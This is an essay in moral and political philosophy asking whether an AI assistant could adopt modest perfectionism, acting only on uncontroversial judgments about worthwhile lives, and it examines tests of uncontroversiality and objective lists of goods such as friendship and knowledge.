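# Modest perfectionism: can an AI assistant rely only on uncontroversial judgments of what is worthwhile and what is worthless?

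## What modest perfectionism claims

Perfectionism is the view in moral and political philosophy that some activities and ways of life are objectively better than others, and that institutions or advisers may act on this. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism* (2021), Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Marx all held versions of it. The opposing view, neutrality, is that an institution or adviser should not favour one conception of the good life over another. Modest perfectionism lets them act only on uncontroversial judgments, such as that friendship is good for people. Philosophers developed it, usually under the name "moderate perfectionism", as a theory of what governments may do. It could also be a policy for an AI assistant, since users can ask about their lives and the assistant has to answer somehow.

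Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether she is wasting her life. Over two years she has let her friendships lapse so that she can spend all her free time on a phone game in which the score climbs whether she plays well or badly. She enjoys the game, has a secure job, and neglects no one who depends on her.

A neutral adviser would help her work out what she wants and then help her get it, without giving a verdict. An ambitious perfectionist would answer from a full theory of the good life. If he agreed with Aristotle that the best life develops the powers that make us human, he would tell her that the game uses almost none of them and that she would do better to learn a difficult craft. A modest perfectionist would tell her that friendship is good for nearly everyone, so losing all her friends is probably a real loss. He would not say whether the game ranks below chess, gardening or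 television.

### Perfectionism and neutrality

Most recent debate about perfectionism concerns the state. In *Perfectionism* (2022), an entry in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, Franz Mang and Joseph Chan, who have done much to develop the moderate view, describe perfectionism as the view that the state may support valuable ways of living and discourage bad or worthless ones. Their examples are mild: museum subsidies, public libraries, nature conservation, and lessons about the harm of recreational drugs. Mang points out in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism* that contemporary perfectionists rarely, if ever, want anyone to become perfect.

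*Beyond Public Reason Liberalism* (Mang 2015) distinguishes several kinds of neutrality. Neutrality of effect would require the state to affect all conceptions of the good equally. Few philosophers defend it, because free speech and religious toleration already leave some religious practices weaker than others. Neutrality of aim forbids the state from trying to promote one conception over the rest. Neutrality of justification forbids citizens from citing views of the good life when they argue for a law. If an official gives only secular reasons for a law but privately hopes it will spread her faith, she satisfies neutrality of justification but violates neutrality of aim.

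These distinctions also apply to advice. If the game player asks about her health and a neutral assistant mentions research on loneliness, she may well call an old friend. The assistant would then have influenced her without violating neutrality of aim. It would violate neutrality of aim if it chose that research in order to get her to stop playing.

### Objective goods, pleasure and desire

A perfectionist needs an objective account of what makes a life good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), the philosopher Steven Wall explains that on such an account, what is good does not get its goodness from people's desire for it, and it need not be or cause a pleasant state of mind. Hedonists and desire theorists, who hold rival theories of well-being, reject this. Hedonists hold that only pleasure makes a life go well for the person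 living it. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or what she would want under suitable conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts.

A hedonist would say the player's two years went well unless something else would have given her more enjoyment. A desire theorist would ask whether she would still choose the game if she understood what she was giving up. A perfectionist can say that her life is missing something even if she doesn't feel that it is and wouldn't change it.

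Wall describes two ways to decide what counts as an objective good. Some perfectionists derive the goods from the development of human nature. Others simply propose a list, with items such as friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience. Modest perfectionists use a list, so they do not need a disputed theory of human nature, but they still need some explanation of why knowledge belongs on the list and a high score in a phone game does not. A list need not imply a single best life. If nobody can rank friendship against understanding, lives that combine them in very different proportions can all be good.

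Much of what modest perfectionists want to say does not depend on winning the dispute about well-being. Mang's case for the value of human relationships begins with the relief friends bring from boredom and loneliness, then turns to their help with our projects, and only at the end adds that relationships are usually valuable in themselves. A hedonist can accept the point about loneliness, and a desire theorist can accept the point about projects. But the reasons that the three theories share do not obviously apply to the player, who says she is not lonely and has no project that needs friends. That leaves the claim that relationships are usually valuable in themselves, which only the perfectionist accepts.

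### Worthless, harmful, immoral, unwanted

Calling a pursuit worthless is different from calling it harmful, immoral or unwanted. A pursuit is worthless if it lacks value as a pursuit, harmful if it leaves someone worse off, immoral if it wrongs someone or breaks a moral duty, and unwanted if the person doing it would rather not. A pursuit can have any of the last three faults without being worthless. High-altitude climbing destroys fingers and toes, but many people think it well worth doing. A master forger shows great skill in doing wrong. A child may not want the piano practice that she will later be glad of. Conversely, the man in the philosophers' stock example who spends his days counting blades of grass harms no one, wrongs no one and likes counting, so if there is a problem with how he lives, it can only be that his pursuit is worthless.

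Philosophers themselves conflate these verdicts. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, defines "impoverished" ways of life as those highly deficient in the goods on the list. His main example is hard-drug addiction, and nearly everything he cites against it is a harm: paranoia, depression, organ damage, overdose, painful withdrawal. Only the addict's alienation from other people concerns a missing good. His other example, from the philosopher Simon Caney, is a life of endlessly repeated monotonous labour, where the complaint is about what the life lacks.

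Mixing judgments about harm with judgments about worth can make agreement about worth look wider than it is. People who agree that addiction is terrible may be agreeing only that it causes liver damage and overdoses. A neutral adviser can also warn about these harms, at least to a user who cares about staying alive, so such a warning does not show that the adviser needed perfectionism. Agreement that something is worthless has to be shown separately from agreement that it is harmful.

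### The doubt about knowledge, and the modest reply

The obvious objection to perfectionism is that nobody may know well enough which lives are worthwhile. John Rawls, the American political philosopher whose work shaped this debate, used the term "burdens of judgment" for the reasons to expect careful and sincere people to disagree about such things. The evidence is complex and conflicting, people weigh the same considerations differently, key concepts are vague, and each person's whole experience of life affects how she reads the evidence. Often there are serious considerations on both sides, and people must choose among things they cherish. If all this leads thoughtful people to different conclusions about how to live, an adviser who feels sure of his own conclusions needs to explain why.

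A separate objection is that even if some lives are better than others, the state cannot legitimately act on this. In *Can Local Comparative Judgements Justify Moderate Perfectionism?*, Kugelberg (2021) sets out the usual argument that citizens are owed reasons whose relevance they can all appreciate, and that reasonable citizens disagree about the good life. Mang reports that worries about legitimacy and respect have appealed to neutralists more than the worry that the state is fallible. For an assistant, fallibility may well be the more important worry, since it has no power to coerce people but gives a great many opinions.

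Modest perfectionists answer the epistemic objection by claiming less. In his thesis, Mang considers the challenge "who can decide what is good for all people?" and replies that a perfectionist need not be an expert on the good life. He proposes "qualified judgments" that something is good or bad for most, if not all, people. For example, physical health is of great value to most people, and compulsive gambling does most people serious harm. The qualification allows for exceptions, such as a hermit who gains nothing from company or a novelist who writes better on drugs. Chan, by contrast, holds that a hard-drug addict's way of life is impoverished for everyone. As Mang says, a qualified judgment carries a lighter burden of proof. But it is still a claim about what is good for people, and an opinion poll could not establish it.

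The modest perfectionist claims less in order to be more confident in what he claims. He drops the ranking of goods, the ideal of the best life and, in Mang's version, the claim to speak for every person. He keeps a safe zone, the set of judgments of worth and worthlessness secure enough to act on. Each concession makes the remaining judgments harder to attack but less able to settle the questions people have.

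### Comprehensive and moderate perfectionism

Mang distinguishes moderate perfectionism from its main rival, comprehensive perfectionism, using Rawls's term "comprehensive doctrine", which means a systematic religious, philosophical or moral view of what matters in life. Comprehensive perfectionists base their politics on such a doctrine. Thomas Hurka starts from an Aristotelian account of human nature, Joseph Raz from a doctrine of autonomy, and Jiang Qing from a form of Confucianism. Moderate perfectionists use piecemeal judgments that assume neither the truth of any comprehensive doctrine nor a particular ranking of goods. One such judgment is that deep personal relations contribute to a good life. Mang thinks the claim that filial piety contributes to a good life does not qualify, because it is unclear why anyone who did not already favour Confucianism should accept it.

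Chan divides the goods into agency goods, which are virtues such as courage and practical wisdom, and prudential goods, such as friendship and aesthetic experience. He prefers to avoid direct coercion, so the state should subsidise and inform where it can rather than ban. He also favours a perfectionism with many centres, in which civil society does much of the promoting.

Moderate perfectionists prefer gentle means, but so do comprehensive perfectionists such as Raz and Wall. These means still involve force, because taxes pay for them. Wall (2017), in *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, suggests that anyone who thinks all state action is coercive should distinguish direct from indirect coercion. Mang uses this distinction to compare two art policies. Under one, the state sends adults to a three-year art course and imprisons those who refuse. Under the other, it spends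 a small part of its tax revenue on museums and voluntary classes. A citizen for whom art has no value has a strong complaint against the first policy and a much weaker one against the second, which leaves him free to live as he likes.

In a 2014 review of Chan's *Confucian Perfectionism* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wall doubts that anyone needs the moderate form. Chan had argued that comprehensive perfectionists endanger civility because they pursue the whole truth in politics. By civility he means the willingness of citizens to give one another reasons they can share and to limit the depth of their disagreements. Wall questions this argument because a comprehensive doctrine can itself count civility as a value, as Confucianism does, and so give its followers their own reasons for restraint. He also worries that open-textured values such as benevolence and righteousness may be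 too thin to guide action without the tradition which gives them their content.

In reply to the point about civility, Mang is willing to suppose that a comprehensive perfectionism could be civil and sophisticated. But he is looking for shared norms by which citizens justify power to one another, and it would be unreasonable to expect them all to accept that doctrine or argue in its terms. Its supporters could show the public only its uncontroversial parts, but Mang finds it unclear how a government could keep the rest out of sight. He also thinks civility requires a judgment to be sound as well as widely shared, because officials who knowingly appeal to widespread racist beliefs fail to respect citizens as rational people.

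This seems a good answer to the first half of Wall's doubt, but it doesn't answer the second. Mang partly concedes that half when he discusses filial piety, since he too thinks that a distinctively Confucian value loses its support outside Confucianism. He therefore relies on broad goods, such as friendship or knowledge, which are named in general terms and belong to no single tradition. But "friendship" gives an adviser even less to go on than "filial piety" does. Mang's best evidence that broad goods can guide action is that the value of aesthetic experience gives the state a reason to support art and literature. That is enough to guide a ministry of culture, but it is much less clear that it would be enough to guide advice to one woman about a phone game.

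### From the state to the assistant

These philosophers wrote about governments, but an assistant cannot tax or imprison anyone. It therefore automatically meets Chan's condition about direct coercion, and the dispute over tax money mostly does not apply. It can still influence people. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that a state which changes the consequences of people's options manipulates them and treats them as unable to decide on the merits. An assistant that gives the player honest reasons and leaves the choice to her does neither, though it could still manipulate her by giving her a slanted selection of them.

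An assistant also deals with one person at a time. Mang's defence of state policy relies on spreading benefits across many people. The hermit who gets nothing from support for relationships may gain from support for art or knowledge. But if an assistant gives the hermit bad advice, good advice to someone else does not make up for it. "Most, if not all, people" is a sensible basis for a state budget, but it does not settle whether the player is one of the exceptions. The assistant has an advantage here because it can ask her, while the state usually cannot draw such fine distinctions between citizens.

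Yet an assistant may have such conversations with a very large number of people, and a slight lean repeated across all of them starts to resemble a public policy. Ronald Dworkin, a leading defender of neutrality, thought a society's ideas about how to live should arise "organically by the decisions of millions of people". A neutralist could fairly say that a single widely used assistant threatens this more than any museum subsidy. A perfectionist could answer, as George Sher does about governments, that some influence is unavoidable and that exerting it deliberately need not make people less autonomous. The argument from civility is at least as strong here, because users hold every sort of religious and moral view, and an assistant that argued from one of them would serve users who held other views badly.

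Whether modest perfectionism could work for an assistant therefore depends on whether a safe zone exists once someone asks exactly what makes a judgment uncontroversial, whether that zone is large enough to help a person like the player, whose question is only partly about friendship, and whether a language model can find its border. Defenders of the view have mostly argued about these matters with governments in mind.

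## Tests for calling a judgment uncontroversial

A modest perfectionist needs a way to decide which judgments are uncontroversial, and philosophers have meant at least four things by that word. A judgment may be uncontroversial because nearly everyone accepts it, because the case for it is very strong, because no reasonable person could reject it, or because a theory makes accepting it part of the definition of "reasonable". These tests give different results, even for the judgment that friendship is worthwhile.

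The tests also suit different worries. Someone who fears that an adviser will be wrong about how to live wants a test that picks out true judgments. If the fear is instead that the adviser will press his views on people who don't share them, the test needs to pick out judgments those people could accept. A judgment can be true or acceptable without being both, so a test that settles one worry may do nothing for the other.

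### Actual agreement

The simplest test is to ask people whether they agree with a judgment and count the answers. It needs a sentence stating the judgment, a population to ask and a threshold for agreement. Unanimity would be too high a threshold. In *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, a thesis defending a moderate form of perfectionism, Tahzib (2019) doubts that all real citizens would endorse anything, however general. He thinks the best version of the test requires only widespread endorsement.

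He expects many judgments to pass that version. Many people accept abstract ideals such as intellectual and artistic excellence, just as many accept freedom and equality. He also thinks very many people would probably agree that someone wholly consumed by drug addiction does not live a meaningful life, at least as many as would agree on an equally specific claim about the level of taxation. He cites no survey to support this.

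The result depends on whom one asks. Mang notes that many people in the West value mutual respect and parental care without valuing filial piety as many Asian people do. "Filial piety contributes to a good life" might therefore pass easily in one country and fail in another. A company whose assistant has users in both countries would first have to choose which population to count, and it could not make that choice by counting.

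More seriously, most people can be wrong, as Mang's example of widespread racist beliefs shows. He therefore requires a judgment to be sound as well as widely accepted. If acceptance were enough, a critic could say that moderate perfectionists were more like politicians than philosophers.

Judgments about how to live can go wrong in the same way. In many past societies, most people would probably have agreed that a woman who never married had wasted her life. An adviser who relied on counting how many people agreed would have told her so. Tahzib similarly objects that this approach gives authority to whatever unjust beliefs prevail.

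Still, a count can help rule judgments out. If a large minority sincerely rejects a judgment after thinking about it, the judgment is controversial in the ordinary sense, and a modest perfectionist is committed to not acting on such judgments. Wide agreement is less informative, because people may agree for bad reasons or understand a vague sentence in different ways.

### Evidence

One can also examine the reasons for a judgment rather than count the people who accept it. In his 2013 article, Mang set two conditions for his qualified judgments, which say that something is good or bad for most, if not all, people. These judgments should be accepted beyond reasonable doubt and should not rely on any comprehensive doctrine.

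Kugelberg points out that "beyond reasonable doubt" can be read as a prediction about what people accept or as a claim about what it would be unreasonable to deny. Mang's footnote favours the second reading, since he explains the phrase as meaning that there are "sufficient epistemic reasons" to accept the judgment. That is a lower standard than the phrase suggests, because a historian can have sufficient reason to believe that a letter is genuine while admitting that a careful colleague might doubt it.

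The condition about doctrines is easier to apply. One lists the reasons for a judgment and removes any that work only for people who hold a particular religious or philosophical system. The judgment passes if the remaining reasons are strong enough to support it. For example, the claim that God made us for fellowship gives an atheist no reason to think friendship is good, but she does have reason to think so if friends help us through illness and make good news more enjoyable.

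A critic might say that no reasons are independent of particular doctrines, because a full defence of any value eventually depends on claims in ethics, metaphysics and the theory of knowledge. Mang considers a similar challenge in his later chapter and replies that moderate perfectionists do not offer complete justifications and need only enough reasons that do not depend on the truth of a particular doctrine. This seems right as far as it goes. People knew that seven and five make twelve long before anyone had a good theory of what numbers are, and someone can likewise know that friendship is good for people without knowing what ultimately makes it good.

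Mang also uses people's reports about themselves. Many people would sincerely say that relationships contribute to their own good lives, and he thinks it would be absurd to dismiss them all as victims of false consciousness. These reports are better evidence than a general poll. People who say that their friends improve their lives are speaking from experience, unlike those who pitied the unmarried woman without having lived a life like hers.

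The case for art is weaker. Mang says that art may give insight into the human condition, allow a kind of spiritual purgation, and call a community's dominant worldview into question. All three reasons are plausible, but a person can also gain insight from history or long conversations, and can question her society by travelling. So the reasons better support the claim that art is good to have in one's life than the claim that a life without it is missing something. Mang himself accepts that art may have no value for some people.

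People who agree that art is good may still disagree about what counts as good art. Mang distinguishes ranking valuable things differently, as when one person prefers Chinese painting and another prefers Western painting, from denying that something has any value, as some people do with postmodern art. He thinks outright denial is less common, and that when it happens the two sides can step back and ask whether the disputed works have the features that make other art valuable. This is a sensible way to argue, but it may not settle the dispute. Admirers and critics of a pile of bricks in a gallery, for example, disagree about whether it has one such feature, insight into the human condition. The judgment that "art is good for most people" can therefore pass the evidence test while the value of many particular kinds of art remains undecided.

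The test's main weakness is that nobody can measure how much doubt remains. Mang presents everyday observations about loneliness and mutual help, and most readers will find them convincing. But the person who assembles the case usually also decides whether it is strong enough. Rawls's burdens of judgment also apply, since people's experience affects how they weigh evidence. An adviser who has always had close friends, for example, may underrate the case for solitude.

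Mang later claimed less for the test. In 2013 he expected all rational and reflective people to accept his qualified judgments. In his later chapter, replying to Tahzib, he says that perfectionists do not have to maintain that any of their judgments "cannot be reasonably rejected", and he acknowledges in a footnote that this departs from the earlier article. Tahzib had complained that moderate perfectionists never made clear what they meant when they said that reasonable people could not reject a judgment. Tahzib thought one could sensibly argue that any of their judgments was open to reasonable rejection, and that showing empirically that all reasonable people accept them would be daunting.

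Mang argues that a perfectionist can take political justification seriously without the strong claim, which he does not try to prove. In his view, citizens should do their best to offer sound reasons whose force does not depend on a comprehensive doctrine, and some judgments about the good life are convincing, widely accepted and not highly controversial. Civility depends on whether appealing to these judgments must damage relations between citizens, and he thinks it need not.

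This seems to be an improvement, because a claim about every reasonable person is very hard to establish, and one reasonable person who disagrees could refute it. But "not highly controversial" is a matter of degree, so there is no longer a sharp line between judgments that are safe to rely on and those that aren't. A modest perfectionist who adopts Mang's later view must also accept that some people who reject his judgments may be reasonable.

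### Idealised agreement

Many neutralists want the stronger guarantee that Mang gave up. They ask whether a judgment is acceptable to every reasonable person, and they define "reasonable person" within their theory. The group that must find a decision acceptable is called the justificatory constituency. For Jonathan Quong, whose book *Liberalism Without Perfection* is the main recent defence of neutrality, this group consists of imaginary citizens of a just liberal society.

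According to Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong’s Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, these citizens all regard one another as free and equal and view society as a fair system of cooperation. They recognise that people like them will disagree about religion, morality and philosophy, so they think laws need reasons that all of them can accept. Each also holds some liberal conception of justice, in which basic rights take priority over aims such as economic efficiency, and puts it ahead of their other values in politics.

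Quong then distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. In a justificatory disagreement, people share basic premises but draw different conclusions from them. Two citizens may both care about fairness but disagree about whether it requires a high inheritance tax or forbids one. Each can see the other's argument as an appeal to something they both value. In a foundational disagreement, people have no shared premise that could settle the matter. This may be the case when a monk who thinks life is for worshipping God and a hedonist who thinks it is for pleasure disagree about how to spend a Sunday.

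According to Quong, reasonable people's disagreements about justice are always justificatory, while their disagreements about the good life are almost always foundational. The state may act despite a justificatory disagreement, because even its opponents can recognise the values behind the decision. If it acts despite a foundational one, it gives some citizens no reason they can recognise as one. Quong uses this asymmetry to rule out perfectionist laws while allowing laws about taxes and rights, which people also dispute.

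Perfectionists reply that many disagreements about the good look justificatory. Two councillors who argue over whether to fund an orchestra or a sculpture park usually agree that art is worth having. If the state can promote fairness despite disagreement about what fairness requires, it is hard to see why similar disagreement about art should stop it from promoting art.

Quong's answer depends on how he defines his constituency. His citizens accept liberal principles of justice by definition, so their disagreements about justice always take place within a shared framework. The definition doesn't require them to accept any claim about the good life. As Billingham explains, we therefore can't say that all of them accept even a very general claim of this kind, or one of Mang's qualified judgments. It doesn't help that nearly everyone in Britain or Japan values friendship, because Quong's citizens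 are hypothetical.

A single possible dissenter is therefore enough to make a judgment controversial. Kugelberg gives the example of a hedonist who thinks that a life of drug use could be excellent if it were pleasant enough and otherwise normal. Similarly, a contemplative might believe that close attachments distract people from God, and that most people would live better without them. If she votes, pays her taxes and respects everyone's rights, she counts as reasonable on Quong's definition, so the judgment that deep friendship contributes to a good life is controversial.

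Kugelberg concludes that perfectionists cannot refute Quong by appealing to what seems reasonable in ordinary speech. He asks whether a devout group is unreasonable to say that a life of music and philosophy lacks spirituality, or whether thrill-seekers are unreasonable to say that only a life of constant excitement is worth living. There is no answer to whether all reasonable people agree until we decide whether these people belong to the constituency, and that decision almost settles the answer. He has a separate objection, about relative and absolute value, to arguments that compare whole lives.

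The same point counts against Quong. Billingham finds that Quong gives surprisingly little argument for his definition and often relies on Rawls's authority. When Quong does address what justifies the definition, he leaves the answer to reasonable citizens, which doesn't help someone still choosing between definitions. A perfectionist could define a rival constituency whose members must accept Mang's qualified judgments. Disagreements about friendship would then become justificatory, and the state could act on the value of friendship. Quong admits that he has no well-developed objection to such a theory, though he doubts that a perfectionist would have any motive to construct it.

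Kugelberg calls the result a stalemate, but it is a worse problem for anyone looking for judgments that an assistant can safely rely on. Two theorists can apply the same test to the same sentence about friendship and get opposite results, and no discovery about friendship would change either result. Quong designed the test to identify which reasons can make the use of political power legitimate, not to find out whether friendship is good. A judgment that fails his test may still be as certain as anything we believe about how to live, so an adviser would be wrong to call it doubtful because it failed.

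### Stipulation

Tahzib agrees with Quong that any workable theory of public justification must idealise people heavily, and that a reasonable citizen must accept freedom, fairness and equality. But he sees no principled reason to stop there, so he explicitly adds three perfectionist axioms of moral, intellectual and artistic excellence. Someone who rejects the intrinsic value of artistic excellence then counts as unreasonable, and her objection to a subsidy for an art gallery has no more force than the objection of someone who rejects equality.

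Under this requirement, a citizen is unreasonable only if she denies that the three excellences can be reasons in politics. She need not visit galleries or organise her life around any of them, just as a person can accept that health is good and still not go to the gym. Not every kind of art passes the test. Tahzib suggests fumage, a surrealist technique of painting with smoke, as one that might fail.

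Rawls started from an idea of society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal persons. To justify choosing these axioms, Tahzib adds that society is also "a striving for human flourishing". He defends this idea by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and firm convictions until they fit together. He says that the idea is attractive in its own right, that something like it goes back to Aristotle, and that it fits convictions many people already hold. For example, he takes the reaction to the burning of Notre Dame to show that most people think states should preserve great buildings.

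Mang objects that this risks arguing in a circle. If reasonable citizens must accept certain perfectionist views by definition, then showing that all reasonable citizens accept them is "preaching to the converted". He thinks a perfectionist should give reasons for the judgments and explain why they matter in practice, and that redefining who counts as reasonable does neither.

Tahzib had already considered a similar charge in his thesis, that such a theory wins by stipulation and makes public justification redundant. He writes, "At some level, I think this charge is accurate," but he regards public justification as a heuristic device, a vivid way of working out what follows from deeper commitments. On his view, calling a policy acceptable to all reasonable people just means that it follows from the right conception of society. He adds that Quong's theory is open to the same charge, since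 what Quong's constituency accepts also depends on the commitments he built into it.

Tahzib also accepts a limit on how "reasonable" can be defined. He says that defining reasonable people as those who accept Christian doctrine, and justifying that definition by a Christian conception of society, would make a mockery of public justification, because "reasonable" would no longer bear any relation to its ordinary meaning. He thinks his own axioms stay close enough to the ordinary meaning and still leave room for reasonable disagreement about matters such as religion.

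The reply explains why someone might want a constituency, but the argument is still circular. It now depends on whether society is a striving for flourishing and whether art belongs to flourishing. A hedonist could accept the first claim and reject the second, because he thinks people flourish by enjoying themselves. To answer him, Tahzib would have to argue that artistic excellence makes lives better. Mang notes that Tahzib has given some reasons for this. But then the case depends on those reasons, and stipulating the axiom does not make them any better. If they are good, a perfectionist can offer them directly.

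### Friendship and art under the four tests

The table applies the tests to a judgment that almost everyone finds easy and to one that is somewhat harder. The entries for actual agreement are predictions of what a count of people's opinions would show.

| Test | "Deep friendship contributes to a good life" | "Art contributes to a good life" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual agreement | Very likely passes, though this would not show that the majority is right. | Probably passes as a general statement. Support would probably fall if the question named postmodern art. |
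| Evidence | Passes if it is limited to "most, if not all, people", which allows for hermits. | Passes less securely with the same limit. People can find some of the benefits elsewhere, and particular kinds of art remain in dispute. |
| Idealised agreement | Fails on Quong's definition of a reasonable person. Passes if the definition requires acceptance of Mang's qualified judgments. | Fails on Quong's definition and passes on the perfectionist one, exactly as friendship does. |
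| Stipulation | Does not follow directly from Tahzib's three axioms, which do not name friendship. | Artistic excellence is an axiom, so art counts as a reason in politics. It does not follow that art improves every person's life. |

Most people would say that the judgment about friendship is more secure than the one about art. Idealised agreement cannot show this difference, since both judgments fail on one definition and pass on the other. Stipulation puts them in the wrong order, at least on Tahzib's present list. He says that reasonable citizens would recognise the worth of a life that includes a good family and a few very good friends, and he could add an axiom about friendship. But he would be adding it because he already knew that friendship was valuable. Only a count or an examination of the evidence could show that art is the harder case.

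### What a developer could apply

An assistant's developer could apply the evidence test first and then use a count as a check, which is close to Mang's later position. For friendship, the developer would write out the exact judgment, including "most, if not all, people", and list the reasons for it. It would remove any reasons that depend on a religion or a philosophical system, then ask people from opposed traditions to challenge the rest. If the remaining reasons held up, the developer would find out whether any large group of likely users still sincerely rejected the judgment. If one did, the developer would not treat the judgment as uncontroversial, even if it thought the judgment true.

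The exact wording of a judgment matters. The process might admit "art contributes to the good life of most, if not all, people" but exclude "a life without art is impoverished", although the two can sound alike in conversation. An assistant that learned only that "art is uncontroversial" could easily move from the first claim to the second.

Asking staff, or a language model, whether any reasonable person could reject the judgment would produce answers that are hard to interpret, because each respondent would use their own definition of "reasonable". Someone who thinks it unreasonable to dislike company, for example, would report that no reasonable person dislikes it. Asking for the best argument against the judgment, and how strong it is, would at least give other people an argument to inspect.

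The developer would still have to choose how much dissent is too much, since Mang's account doesn't specify a threshold, and trust its own view of when a case is strong enough. Outside critics could reduce the risk that everyone involved shares a blind spot, but they could not remove it, because everyone in a given period can share one. The process also would not show that friendship is valuable in itself rather than useful and pleasant, because the reasons that convince people from opposed traditions tend to be practical.

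It also wouldn't prove anything about a particular user. Suppose the assistant tells the woman with the phone game that losing her friends is probably a real loss, and she answers that she has thought about it carefully and is better off without them. The assistant could say that this would be unusual and explain why friendship matters to most people, but it would have no grounds for telling her that no reasonable person could hold that view.

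## Friendship, knowledge and achievement as agreed goods

Even if it is safe to judge that friendship is good for most people, that judgment alone would give an adviser little guidance. Philosophers who defend objective accounts of well-being have proposed lists of goods, which usually include friendship, knowledge and achievement.

### The lists

John Finnis, a philosopher of law in the Catholic natural-law tradition, named seven basic goods in 1980: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. James Griffin listed accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations and what he called the components of human existence, such as autonomy and a body that works, in 1986. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) gives pleasure, knowledge and virtue as examples of things good in themselves, and he also defends achievement and close relationships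 in his earlier book *The Best Things in Life*.

More recently, Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) proposed achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Rice's *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples, and *The Elements of Well-Being* has almost the same list. Mang names deep personal relations, aesthetic experience, understanding, practical reason, leisure and several virtues, and his thesis adds knowledge, recreation and sincerity.

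| List | Close relationships | Knowledge | Achievement | Pleasure | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnis | Yes | Yes | No | No | Life, play, aesthetic experience, practical reasonableness, religion |
| Griffin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Components of human existence |
| Hurka | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Virtue |
| Fletcher | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Happiness, self-respect, virtue |
| Rice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Autonomy |
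| *The Elements of Well-Being* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Autonomy |
| Mang | Yes | Yes | No | No | Aesthetic experience, practical reason, leisure, recreation, courage, moral integrity, perseverance, sincerity |

Every list in the table includes close relationships, and all but Fletcher's include knowledge. Achievement has less support than its use as a stock example suggests, since Finnis and Mang both leave it out, and Mang is the only moderate perfectionist in the table.

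A philosopher who leaves a good off a list doesn't always reject it. Mang ends his lists with "etc." and "and so on". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wall groups Richard Arneson with Finnis and Griffin as philosophers who identify perfection with a list of goods. He adds that such philosophers need not try to produce a complete list and may think the attempt misguided. George Sher also defends objective goods, and Mang cites Sher's discussion when he includes knowledge.

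The overlap is limited evidence that these goods are uncontroversial. The philosophers have read one another and work in much the same academic tradition, so their lists are not independent.

Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list of goods. He suggests that when knowledge seems good for someone, she benefits from reaching a goal she had set herself or from exercising an intellectual virtue, so listing knowledge separately would count the same benefit twice. Both his view and the view that knowledge is itself a good imply that an astronomer benefits from working out the age of a star. They differ about knowledge gained without effort or curiosity, such as the name of a capital city overheard on a quiz show. An adviser who agreed with Fletcher would still encourage a user who wanted to learn astronomy.

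Fletcher also proposes a test for whether something belongs on the list. We imagine two people whose lives contain the same goods in the same amounts, then give one of them something extra, such as a friendship. If her life now seems to go better for her, friendship probably belongs on the list. Fletcher treats this result as evidence, but thinks further argument could overturn it, partly because a good's usefulness may distract us. Someone who imagines the extra friendship may be thinking of the practical help a friend gives, such as lifts to the airport.

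### Agency goods and prudential goods

Many of the goods on Mang's list are virtues, which Chan calls agency goods, and these raise a problem that prudential goods such as friendship do not. Chan's own examples of agency goods include justice and temperance. Mang explains that agency goods constitute a good life, while prudential goods contribute to one. For example, courage is part of how a person lives, whereas a friendship is something her life can gain or lose. Chan thinks judgments about both kinds of good are beyond reasonable disagreement.

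He may be right, but people could be agreeing about two different things, what makes a life good and what contributes to a person's well-being. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *The folk concept of the good life*, gave participants stories about people who wronged members of another group with their own society's approval. When participants judged a person's character to be bad, a large majority became much less willing to say that he had a good life. The same judgment had no effect on how they rated his happiness or well-being.

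So people may agree that an unjust man does not live a good life and still deny that his injustice makes him worse off. This fits badly with Fletcher's listing virtue among the things that make life go better for the person who lives it. The stories were about wronging others, so the result may not extend to courage. A timid person often misses things that she wants, and most people would probably say that she is worse off for it.

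When the woman with the phone game asks whether she is wasting her life, she could be asking how well it is going for her or whether it is a good life in this broader sense. She has wronged nobody, so the prudential goods matter most for her question.

### What an entry commits one to

Someone who lists friendship as a good claims only that it adds something of value to a life, which philosophers call a pro tanto claim. A particular friendship may still do more harm than good overall, for example by keeping a recovering alcoholic going to the pub.

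The claim also does not specify how to weigh the goods. As Fletcher points out, two philosophers could accept all six of his goods and still disagree about how they combine. One might hold that the goods count equally and that some amount of any one of them is enough for a good life, while the other might hold that some are necessary, so that a brilliant physicist without friends could not have a good life however much she achieved. Choosing between goods that conflict therefore takes a further argument.

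The claim that friendship is good also doesn't imply that a life without friends is bad. Fletcher describes his list as only half of a theory, because it leaves out whatever makes a life go worse. Some list theorists go further. According to the list theory in *The Elements of Well-Being*, a life full of pleasure and satisfied desires could still be of low quality because it lacked goods such as friendship and knowledge. Mang says that a life with no deep relationships is "very likely lonely, boring, and inauthentic". An adviser can ask a user whether she is lonely or bored, but Mang's reasons, which are mostly about comfort, help and affection, don't seem to support calling such a life inauthentic.

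Some people object to objective lists because they expect list theorists to force the goods on everyone. Fletcher replies that a list only names what is good for people, and that something being good for you does not mean others may force it on you.

### The convergence argument

A modest perfectionist can argue that even people who reject objective lists have reason to value friendship, because rival theories of well-being also support it. Fletcher distinguishes theories of which things are good for us from theories of why they are good. He contrasts the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, with the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them. People can agree that theft is wrong without agreeing on why, and the same may be true of the claim that friendship is good.

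According to the convergence argument, hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists can agree that friendship is good for most people. Most people enjoy having friends, which gives the hedonist a reason to accept the judgment. They also want friends, and would presumably go on wanting them if they knew more, which gives the desire theorist a reason to agree with the list theorist. An adviser can therefore say that friendship is good for most people without knowing which theory is right. The argument can't establish a judgment about everyone, because the hedonist's and the desire theorist's support depends on what people enjoy and want.

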